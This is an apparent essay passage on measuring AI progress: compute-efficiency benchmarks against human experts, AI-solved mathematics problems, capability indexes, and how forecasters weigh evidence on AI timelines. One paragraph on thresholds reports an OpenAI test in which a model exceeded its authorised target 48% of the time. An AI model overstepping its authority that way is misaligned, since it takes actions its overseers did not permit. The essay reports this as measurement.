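Because the coding agent is fixed, a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budget and coding agent as the models but no AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

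The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time to reach a score the model reached with 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
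| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 was therefore very likely more efficient than the best human attempts, but the size of its lead is uncertain because there were only eight tasks and results differed enormously between them. The comparison favours the experts in one way, since it sets a model's typical run against the best of several experts. Opus 5.5 was also far cheaper, averaging $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert.

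The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. But the quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration. At these rates, three months of progress would double a model's efficiency but improve its final results by only about 15%.

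Both trends can hold because the last improvements usually take the longest, as in METR's comparison of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. A model can match the expert's final score in half the time, for a multiplier of 2, and still finish only 5% ahead. A company that is short of chips would benefit a lot from this model, much more than someone hoping for results that experts can't reach.

Models still made some basic errors of judgement. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it had little basis for distinguishing real improvements from luck.

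Models were also weak at predicting how an experiment would turn out, which would save a researcher from running it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Models' predictions have improved steadily but slowly, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of the gap between those two levels until October 2030.

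### Whether the two results conflict

TasteVal gives the model a problem and a clear score to improve, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste, calls this skill tactical taste, or "choosing how to climb the mountain". A model that designs an evaluation for METR also has to decide what is worth scoring. Opus 5.5 can easily be better than experts at raising a known score and only borderline at making that decision, so the two results don't conflict.

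On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring rule and the data that models normally use to check their progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts never attempted this version, so the models may compare better with people than these figures suggest.

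If the true effect is a halving, hiding the score sets a model back by one doubling, or about three months at the recent pace. Both models lost a similar share, so there is no sign here that progress is slower without a visible score. The newer model, Opus 5.0, also compensated more sensibly for the missing score. It often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data to test on, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly.

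This is probably the best evidence that judgement improves along with checkable skills, but the task specified which problem to work on and had a definite score. Choosing a research agenda is much less constrained.

### How far mathematics has carried

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, but solving hard problems still takes a lot of judgement. Someone working on a long proof has to choose which intermediate results to try to prove, and may not find out for a long time whether the choice was good. If training on checkable tasks produced only quick, shallow skills, we would expect AI to have trouble with famous open problems.

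*How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August 2026, concluded that mathematical discovery was probably accelerating but that the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of papers on the preprint site arXiv had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but more papers don't necessarily mean more valuable results.

A count of solved problems is more informative. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. The recent results include the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

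The AI results among the top 300 problems don't depend on counterexamples any more than human results do. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. A much higher share could have meant that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A computer can search through a huge number of candidates, and one number is enough to disprove a claim about all numbers, whereas a general proof has to cover every case.

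Counterexamples make up almost the same share of a separate set of results, from papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 78 of these results, or 21%, are counterexamples. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. 42% of the results came with a complete proof that software can check. Most of the results took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, so they didn't require thousands of agents working together.

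Some of the proofs also involved choosing a good approach. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They had failed to extend this result to fractions because they couldn't find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI's model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition.

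In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The model used this trick, and papers by Sauer and others that build on it, to solve two very different problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". The creativity, at least in this case, was in seeing where a known idea would work.

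Jaffe and Sherburn found the same kind of creativity in machine learning. They had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. The more efficient runs mostly combined published methods, and none of the submissions contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that the models were less inventive than people. A task with 40 hours of chip time may not require a new idea.

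The mathematical results are weaker evidence about whether models can choose problems well. OpenAI's model solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems it was given, and people had already judged those problems interesting. Software can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem deserves attention. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but expected that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas in them could do many new things. Someone still has to work out which of those ideas are worth pursuing.

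### Will judgement follow?

People who expect judgement to improve later than checkable skills can point out that training has already taught models to make good choices that aren't checked immediately. A model writing a long proof is rewarded only at the end, but the reward makes all the choices that led to success more likely. As companies train models on longer tasks, more decisions will fall inside a task with a checkable result. For instance, a model that has a month to make a training method cheaper has to decide which of many directions to explore.

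Companies could also train some kinds of judgement directly, for example by having models predict the results of thousands of experiments. They could also train on human grades, even imperfect ones. A grader who picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time gives a signal 54% as strong as a perfect grader's (0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54). Averaging out the noise would take about 3.4 times as many comparisons (1/0.54²), which companies could afford if each comparison cost little. More comparisons wouldn't help if graders consistently preferred the wrong thing.

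Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would keep AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If models' poor judgement were already limiting this research, METR might have noticed. But Anthropic's researchers still supply much of the judgement, so a limit might appear only when models have to replace them.

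People who think judgement needs something current training doesn't supply have a good argument. A scientist can develop good judgement from a few dozen projects, while reinforcement learning typically uses a huge number of attempts. Needing so many attempts is a bigger problem for longer tasks, because each reward takes more time and computing. If it takes two years to find out whether a research direction was good, companies can't collect many thousands of results, and the oldest ones may be out of date before training starts.

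Jaffe and Sherburn themselves warn that progress on TasteVal has come from shallow and moderate optimisation, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, and may slow if further gains require new ideas. OpenAI's internal data also fit poorly with a constant delay. If the horizon on real work lagged 18 months behind the horizon on METR's tasks, it should have grown about as fast as METR's did 18 months earlier. METR's horizon was already growing quickly at that point, but the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly, at least in the four months that Naam examined.

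The improvement in evaluation design means that current methods can probably improve judgement at least somewhat. It's less clear whether they can produce a model that picks good research problems. TasteVal gives models the problem, and TASTE compares their choices only with experts' opinions. A better test would let models choose problems and then track the research until it succeeded or failed. That could take years, and such slow feedback makes this kind of judgement hard to train and measure.

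## Can "better" be a single number, or a yes or no?

A model can improve quickly at one ability and slowly at another, so whether it is better overall may depend on which abilities someone cares about. But if a new model is at least as good as the old one at everything that counts, and better at something, it is better whatever anyone's priorities are. Decision theorists call this dominance. To establish it, we only need to know which model is ahead on each ability, not by how much.

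Claude Fable 5.2 comes close to dominating Fable 5.1. It won every comparison Anthropic published between them, and it costs less per token. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic as saying that it writes up to 30% faster and that testers found it communicates more clearly. Someone who knew only these facts would have no reason to stay with the old model, though some customers may have a task at which the new one is worse.

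GPT-6 Astra almost dominates its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use benchmark at about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra ahead on business workflows, by 69% to 60%, and on the analytical quality of its knowledge work. But Sol presented its work better than any other model, including Astra. Astra may well dominate Sol for an analyst who only wants the right numbers, but not for a consultant who has to hand the document to a client.

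Dominance gets rarer as the list of abilities gets longer. If two models are equally good overall and their strengths are independent, the chance that one of them is ahead on every ability is 25% with three abilities but only 0.2% with ten. Real abilities tend to rise together, so dominance is more common than this, especially between models released years apart.

Noisy tests can also hide dominance. Suppose a new model is better at all ten abilities, and each test has a 90% chance of showing an improvement. All ten will show one only 35% of the time. So one narrow loss in a long table of wins is weak evidence that the new model is worse at anything.

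### How the ranking depends on weights

If neither model dominates, people have to decide how much each ability counts. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's capability index in autumn 2026. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Astra trailed 164 to 167.

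Suppose someone combines the two scores and gives software a weight of w, between 0 and 1. The combined scores are then:

Astra: 166 × (1 − w) + 164 × w = 166 − 2w

Fable 5.1: 164 × (1 − w) + 167 × w = 164 + 3w

The two are equal when w is 0.4. Anyone who gives software a weight above 40% should rank Fable 5.1 first, and anyone who gives it less should rank Astra first. (The overall score already includes some software benchmarks, so software's real share at this point is somewhat higher than 40%.)

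Mathematics was Astra's strength, with a record score of 170, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software. For someone who cares only about these two subjects, Fable 5.1 ranks higher once software's weight exceeds d / (d + 3), where d is Astra's lead in mathematics. That threshold would be 50% for a 3-point lead and 67% for a 6-point lead.

Two people could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which model is better, without either of them making a mistake.

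More testing would be useful, though, because the leads are small. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for o1 and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, are each about 3 points wide. If Astra's true lead overall were 1 point and its true deficit in software were 4, Fable 5.1 would move ahead once software's weight passed 20%. With a lead of 3 and a deficit of 2, that would happen at 60%. Someone who gives software a weight of 90% can be fairly confident in preferring Fable 5.1, while someone who gives it 45% should probably call it a tie.

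A plain average has weights too, even if nobody chose them. If a benchmark has 60 law tasks and 20 biology tasks, law counts three times as much as biology. Some testers publish several indexes so that readers can pick one that suits their work. Artificial Analysis has separate ones for law, medicine, engineering and economics. But the same four tests appear in all of them, and the economics index has only five tests. A model that leads on one of these indexes will usually lead on the others, so leading on all four is much weaker confirmation than leading on four independent tests would be.

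People may also disagree about what belongs on the list. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their test of specialist work, although they consider it bad at software engineering and call OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. That unpleasantness matters a lot to someone who talks to the model all day, but hardly at all to a company whose software sends it documents overnight.

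### Price and speed

Price and speed belong on the list for most users. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had the same list price when Astra came out (Willison, 2026). But Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost $7.09 per task as a coding agent, about 40% less than Fable 5.1 for the same score. Astra dominates Fable 5.1 if only that score and the cost per task count.

The better model usually costs more. We can at least rule out a model if another is at least as good on both price and score and better on one. The remaining models form what economists call the Pareto frontier. On Kan and colleagues' benchmark, nearly all of them came from OpenAI, with one cheap DeepSeek model at the low end. Which of these a customer should choose depends on how much a better result is worth to them.

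That value can often be worked out. Suppose one model costs $2 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while another costs $7 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a person has to fix each failure at a cost of F dollars, the expected cost per task is 2 + 0.2F for the cheap model and 7 + 0.1F for the expensive one. The expensive model is the better choice if fixing a failure costs more than $50. A firm where a fix costs $30 and a firm where a fix costs $300 should therefore choose different models.

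The same approach works for speed. Customers can pay double to make Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times as fast. A job that takes 20 minutes and costs $5 at normal speed then takes 8 minutes and costs $10. The 12 minutes saved are worth $20 if an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour would otherwise sit waiting, but nothing if the job runs overnight.

### How a capability index works

The simplest capability index would average each model's benchmark scores, but models would then score higher just for taking easier tests. This is a serious problem over longer periods, because testers drop benchmarks once models saturate them, so models from different years have few tests in common.

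The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. The curve has the same shape as the one METR fits to task lengths. If a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

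| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of ability to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner. A gain in ability from 140 to 150 raises the ARC-AGI score by 47 percentage points and the WeirdML score by 20, so someone who followed only one of these tests would misjudge the size of the gain.

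Turning the formula around gives a model's ability from its score s:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and the first has a difficulty of 130. Model X takes only the first test, model Z takes only the second, and model Y takes both:

1. X scores 50% on the first test, so its ability is 130.
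2. Y scores 73% on the first test. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1, Y is 1 / 0.1 = 10 points above the test's difficulty, at 140.
3. Y scores only 18% on the second test. Since ln(0.18 / 0.82) is about −1.5, that test must be 15 points above Y, at 155.
4. Z scores 62% on the second test, which puts it 5 points above that test's difficulty, at 160.

Z is therefore 30 points above X. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 95% on the first test, which someone could check.

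Epoch doesn't know the slopes or difficulties in advance, so it estimates them together with the abilities, looking for values that make the observed scores plausible. This gives a range of plausible abilities for each model, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval. The scale's zero and units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Scores near 0% or 100% contribute little to an estimate of a model's ability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 points of ability, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3. A few errors in the answer key would hardly matter in the middle of the range, but near the top they could make one model look several points more capable than another. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

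### What the index captures and what it hides

The index can track progress across many generations of models, which no single benchmark could do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, also uses it to forecast abilities and look for sudden accelerations.

One number can summarise a model only because abilities mostly rise together. If a model's results in mathematics didn't help to predict its results in programming, the formula would fit badly. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, which works because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

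But a single number doesn't show how a model's strengths differ. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. To show some of these differences, Epoch publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that for mathematics and software engineering, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from the benchmarks in that field. Astra's 170 in mathematics therefore means that it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as you would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

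We can't use these versions to judge whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in both fields. Even if models improved enormously at mathematics between those two and only slightly at programming, the score would rise by 20 points in each.

The index also has the faults of the benchmarks it uses. If a company tunes its models towards well-known tests, the index will overestimate them. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than the index suggests. Companies may also publish only their best results. Epoch tries to limit this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report poor results as well as good ones.

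The index doesn't include price or speed. It also leaves out anything that benchmarks scored between 0 and 1 don't measure, including most of the reasons Epoch rejected the work of the two models that rank highest on Epoch's index.

### Why an old model's score can change

By 23 October 2026, Astra's published score had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166, as Mantell and Stewart reported. Scores can rise without any change to the models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Epoch refits the whole index as results come in, so scores can shift even for models with no new results.

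In the example with models X, Y and Z, suppose a fourth model takes both tests, and its results lower the estimated difficulty of the second test from the 155 implied by Y's results to 152. Z then drops from 160 to 157 without answering another question. X stays where it was because the estimated difficulty of the first test hasn't changed.

Such changes can affect comparisons between models. Astra's overall lead over Fable 5.1 grew from 2 points to 3. If Astra still trailed by 3 points in software, the weight on software above which Fable 5.1 comes out ahead rose from 40% to 50%. Someone who gives software a weight of 45% would then have preferred Fable 5.1 in September and Astra in October.

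They also affect estimates of progress. Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, an apparent gain of 8 points. But if refitting had raised scores by another 2 points in between, only 6 of those 8 points would be improvement. It's safer to take both scores from the same edition of the index.

### What "twice as fast" requires

An ordinal scale only ranks things. If three runners finish first, second and third, we know their order but not whether the winner led by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured, so we can say that the temperature rose twice as much today as it did yesterday.

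To say that one system dominates another, we only need to rank them on each ability. "Progress is twice as fast" requires a scale with equal intervals, because it compares the sizes of two improvements. For example, a claim that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed means little unless the scale is specified. "Twice as capable" also requires a point on the scale where capability is zero. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero on that scale is just the freezing point of water.

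The choice of scale can even change whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose the best model gains 5 points in one year and 4 in the next, starting with a horizon of one hour:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 140 | 145 | 149 |
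| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | about 3.5 hours |

Both rows describe the same models in the same order. Progress slowed when measured on the index, where the gain fell from 5 points to 4, but sped up when measured in hours, where the gain rose from 1 hour to about 1.5.

Epoch says that its scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. It also says that other things people care about may not change linearly with index points. The essay that compared measures of AI ability with degrees Celsius argues that calling the scale linear is too strong. The equal intervals come from the logistic formula, which Epoch chose by convention. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark's curve could have a different shape, the data would determine little more than the order of the models.

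The essay's deeper objection is that even a perfect interval scale of performance on benchmark questions would not be an interval scale of ability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but not 50% better.

This objection also applies to time horizons, even though they have a true zero and a familiar unit. In the essay's figures, the 50% horizon went from just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, that one update would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Few people believe that, so even those who trust METR's measurements presumably don't treat each extra hour as the same amount of progress.

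The usual reply is that an imperfect scale can still show a change in trend. If a thermometer's marks are slightly uneven, steady warming will look like a gentle curve, but a sudden bend in the line probably means the weather changed. On Epoch's index, the best models have gained 14 points per year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. By this argument, we can trust that progress sped up, even if we don't know exactly what a point means.

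The reply fails if the scale's units change size at the point where the line bends. The essay suggests that this may have happened. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and reasoning, which reasoning models are good at. These benchmarks' slopes are also about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones, or about twice as steep with a different fitting method. METR's tasks have a similar join between very short tasks and longer ones, so the acceleration in time horizons may not be independent confirmation of the bend.

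The formula is supposed to correct for steeper slopes, so the distortion should be smaller than these ratios. In a rough worst case, it doesn't correct for them at all. Dividing the 14 points per year by 1.5 then leaves about 9, which is still clearly faster than 6, but dividing by 2 leaves 7, which is barely faster. Some acceleration therefore seems likely to me, but its size is much less certain than the figures of 6 and 14 suggest.

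A ranking of models is enough to answer some questions about speed. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of the index. That is between the scores of GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so GLM-5.3 was about six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change this lag, because the models would stay in the same order. If the lag fell to three months next year, we could say that open-weight models were catching up without knowing what a point is worth. But the lag can't show whether the leading models are improving faster than before.

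Another option is to measure something that already has good units, such as the chip time a model needs to match an expert or the hours a person needs to finish a task. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning, but only for that task. The essay similarly suggests replacing arguments about capability in general with specific questions. It treats economic measures as perhaps the least bad summary, because people already know why they care about money and jobs.

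### What a yes-or-no threshold does

Many arguments about AI don't use a scale at all. They ask whether a model can do a job, or whether it has reached human level. A question like this turns gradual improvement into a long period of nothing followed by a jump. Suppose a translation company tests the best available model every six months, and will publish its translations unchecked once it makes fewer than 2 mistakes per 1,000 sentences:

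| Test | Mistakes per 1,000 sentences | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32 | No |
| Second | 16 | No |
| Third | 8 | No |
| Fourth | 4 | No |
| Fifth | 2 | No |
| Sixth | 1 | Yes |

The number of mistakes halved from each test to the next. Someone who saw only the last column would think that the models hadn't improved for two years and then suddenly became good. A second company that accepts up to 10 mistakes would have seen the same jump at the third test. The date of the jump depends on how many mistakes each company accepts, and it isn't evidence that anything unusual happened to the models at that time. Merge rates hid improvement in the same way.

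Thresholds that require perfection hide the most progress. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authority when a task was difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra had done so 1% of the time, both models would have failed a test of whether they ever exceed their authority, even though Astra would have been much safer to use.

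Random variation also matters more near a threshold. A model whose true success rate is exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time, so two equally good models can get opposite results. A pass or fail result is more informative if it comes with the score and its margin of error.

A threshold is still the right tool when the decision itself is yes or no. A company can't half-release a translation, and at some point it has to either check the work or not. Where the threshold should be depends on the costs. Suppose checking a piece of work costs $20, and a mistake that nobody catches costs L dollars. Skipping the check is worthwhile if the model's chance of a mistake times L is less than $20. This means that the model must be right more often than 1 − 20/L:

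| Cost of an uncaught mistake | Success rate needed to skip checking |
|---|---|
| $40 | 50% |
| $400 | 95% |
| $4,000 | 99.5% |

If a new model raises the success rate from 94% to 96%, only the second user should change how they work. The first had already stopped checking, and the third still has to check everything, though both benefit a little from having fewer mistakes to deal with.

The "critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules is a threshold of this kind, because reaching it changes what the company has to do before a release. The standard Hong used is another, because a model that met it could take over the work at Epoch. But usually no decision depends on whether a model counts as AGI, and people who argue about it could learn more by comparing the model's abilities one at a time.

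People making a yes-or-no decision still need the gradual measurements. The translation company could have seen from the first four tests that the models would probably meet its standard within about a year, and started planning. If it had recorded only "no" each time, the sixth test would have come as a surprise.

The jumps may not be visible across the economy. If thousands of companies have different thresholds, models will pass a few of them each month, and total use will rise smoothly. But if a regulator or an insurer sets one standard for everyone, a small improvement in the models could change a whole industry within months.

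## Why do people with different timelines weigh the same progress differently?

Someone who expects transformative AI within two years and someone who expects it in 2060 can agree on every measurement of a new model and still disagree about how much it matters. They may face different decisions, or their views may have led them to expect different results, so the same result surprises one of them more.

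### What each person has to decide

If AI systems speed up AI research, every other ability may arrive sooner, including ones that today's models lack. Someone planning for transformative AI within two years therefore cares most about the skills that research requires, such as writing code and designing experiments. Someone who expects it in several decades usually cares more about whether models are reliable, whether they can learn on the job as a new employee does, and how quickly organisations adopt them.

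Suppose two new models come out. Model A halves the computing power that an AI experiment needs, but makes as many mistakes in office work as its predecessor. Model B is no better at research, but it learns a company's procedures in a week and rarely makes the same mistake twice. An official drafting emergency rules for AI companies and a planner deciding how many accountants a country should train over the next 20 years could agree about what both models can do, but the official should probably give more weight to A and the planner to B.

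The planner still has a reason to watch A. If there is a 10% chance that timelines are short, progress in AI research skills could be the earliest sign that the 20-year plan is useless.

### What each view predicted

How much an improvement matters to a plan is different from how much it should change a forecast. Model B could be worth billions to employers, but it would be no evidence about timelines if everyone had expected a model like it by now.

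By Bayes' rule, the odds of short timelines after a new observation equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if timelines are short divided by its probability if they are long.

Consider two people, one who gives short timelines a 10% chance and one who gives them 70%. Both think that models will probably complete longer coding tasks this year whatever the truth about timelines, with a probability of 0.9 if timelines are short and 0.8 if they are long. For a clear rise in judgement, they say 0.6 and 0.1. When coding tasks do get longer, the first person's odds go from 1 to 9 to 1.125 to 9, because 0.9 / 0.8 is 1.125. That is a probability of 11%. The other results follow in the same way:

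| Observation | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if timelines are long | The 10% believer moves to | The 70% believer moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer coding tasks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% | 72% |
| No longer coding tasks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% | 54% |
| A clear rise in judgement | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% | 93% |
| No clear rise in judgement | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5% | 51% |

Both people treat the evidence the same way, since in each row they multiply their odds by the same number. They still disagree after a rise in judgement only because their starting odds were so far apart.

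The table also shows why someone with a long timeline can reasonably give little weight to another coding record. Ten such records would move someone who starts at 10% to 27% if each were independent evidence, but they aren't. Once a trend is well established, both views predict that it will continue for a while, so the ratio for the next record gets even closer to 1. A sudden stop in the trend would be stronger evidence than another record.

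In practice, people also disagree about the ratios. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, but still treated the fast growth as evidence of short timelines, with a median of three years to AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has become more doubtful about this kind of evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. By August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that the method had huge weaknesses, partly because nobody knows what time horizon a model would need before a company could do without its programmers.

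### Three long or lengthening forecasts

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) predicted that no known method would take language models to AGI. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make them reliable at some fixed kinds of task but not to carry over well to work that is hard to check. Reports of AI systems innovating on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In the 2030s, people would have very useful AI tools but no autonomous AI engineers, at least until somebody found a different approach.

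People who hold this view also expect better programming scores, so they see those scores as almost no evidence for short timelines. But Ruthenis, who didn't expect AI to solve mathematics, said that if it did, the other predictions might no longer hold.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI has also settled many other well-known problems, some with proofs that software has checked, which makes the progress hard to dismiss as hype. Other problems, such as P versus NP, are still open. This record is much closer to the exception than to the forecast, so by Ruthenis's own standard the forecast should be reconsidered. The part about work that is hard to check has held up better, though models have improved somewhat at judgement too.

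A reader asked what would change Ruthenis's mind, and Ruthenis linked to a list. Another reader objected that the list amounted to waiting until language models were already AGI. That reader summarised one item as completing Pokémon in one attempt, and someone else asked why that would require AGI. Claude Fable 5 finished a Pokémon game 15 months later, and few people concluded that AGI had arrived. A test can be informative without settling the question. If a result is three times as likely under one view as under the other, it should shift people towards the first view, even if it is possible under both.

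Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has changed his forecast in both directions. At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. He thought it plausible that progress that year would be very fast, perhaps with models reaching a time horizon of 8 hours by the summer. GPT-5 came out in August and fell well short of that. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut the 25% to about 15%. He thought progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but slower than the short-timeline view had led him to expect.

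In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate again, to just under 30% for the same date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives his reasons. Several models had beaten his expectations, and agents were completing software engineering (SWE) projects that would take a person months, as long as they could easily check their own progress. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought they were about 20 times as long.

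We can estimate how strong he thought the evidence was from how much it changed his odds. Going from 25% to 15% roughly halved them, and going from 15% to just under 30% slightly more than doubled them. The two updates nearly cancelled out, so after more than a year of surprises in both directions, his estimate was only slightly higher than when he started.

Greenblatt also wrote that models had quite bad judgement in many areas, and that their judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He thought AI research would speed up massively if models could use expensive computing more efficiently than the best human experts, but that at the current rate they seemed at least several years from doing so. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time more efficiently than the best human attempts on Jaffe and Sherburn's eight research tasks. This result doesn't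 fully meet his condition, because the tasks had a clear score to improve and the recruited experts may not have been the best in the field, but it came much sooner than his forecast suggested.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view depends less on what the best models can do. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need a long time to turn a new method into products and to change how they work. Progress in mathematics is so only weak evidence against their view, and the slow gains in AI agents' reliability that they helped to measure in 2026 are consistent with it.

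Fast adoption would be stronger evidence against the view that the transition will take decades, especially in work where mistakes do serious harm. There has been some in programming, where Kokotajlo and colleagues were describing an explosion in the usefulness and popularity of coding agents by April 2026. But programmers can test an agent's work before they rely on it, so people on both sides could have predicted that they would adopt AI first. If, within a year or two, hospitals and courts began to use AI's work without checking it, that would be much harder to reconcile with that view.

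### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research should help decide between the two views more than another coding record would. METR spent eleven weeks studying this question at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

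METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

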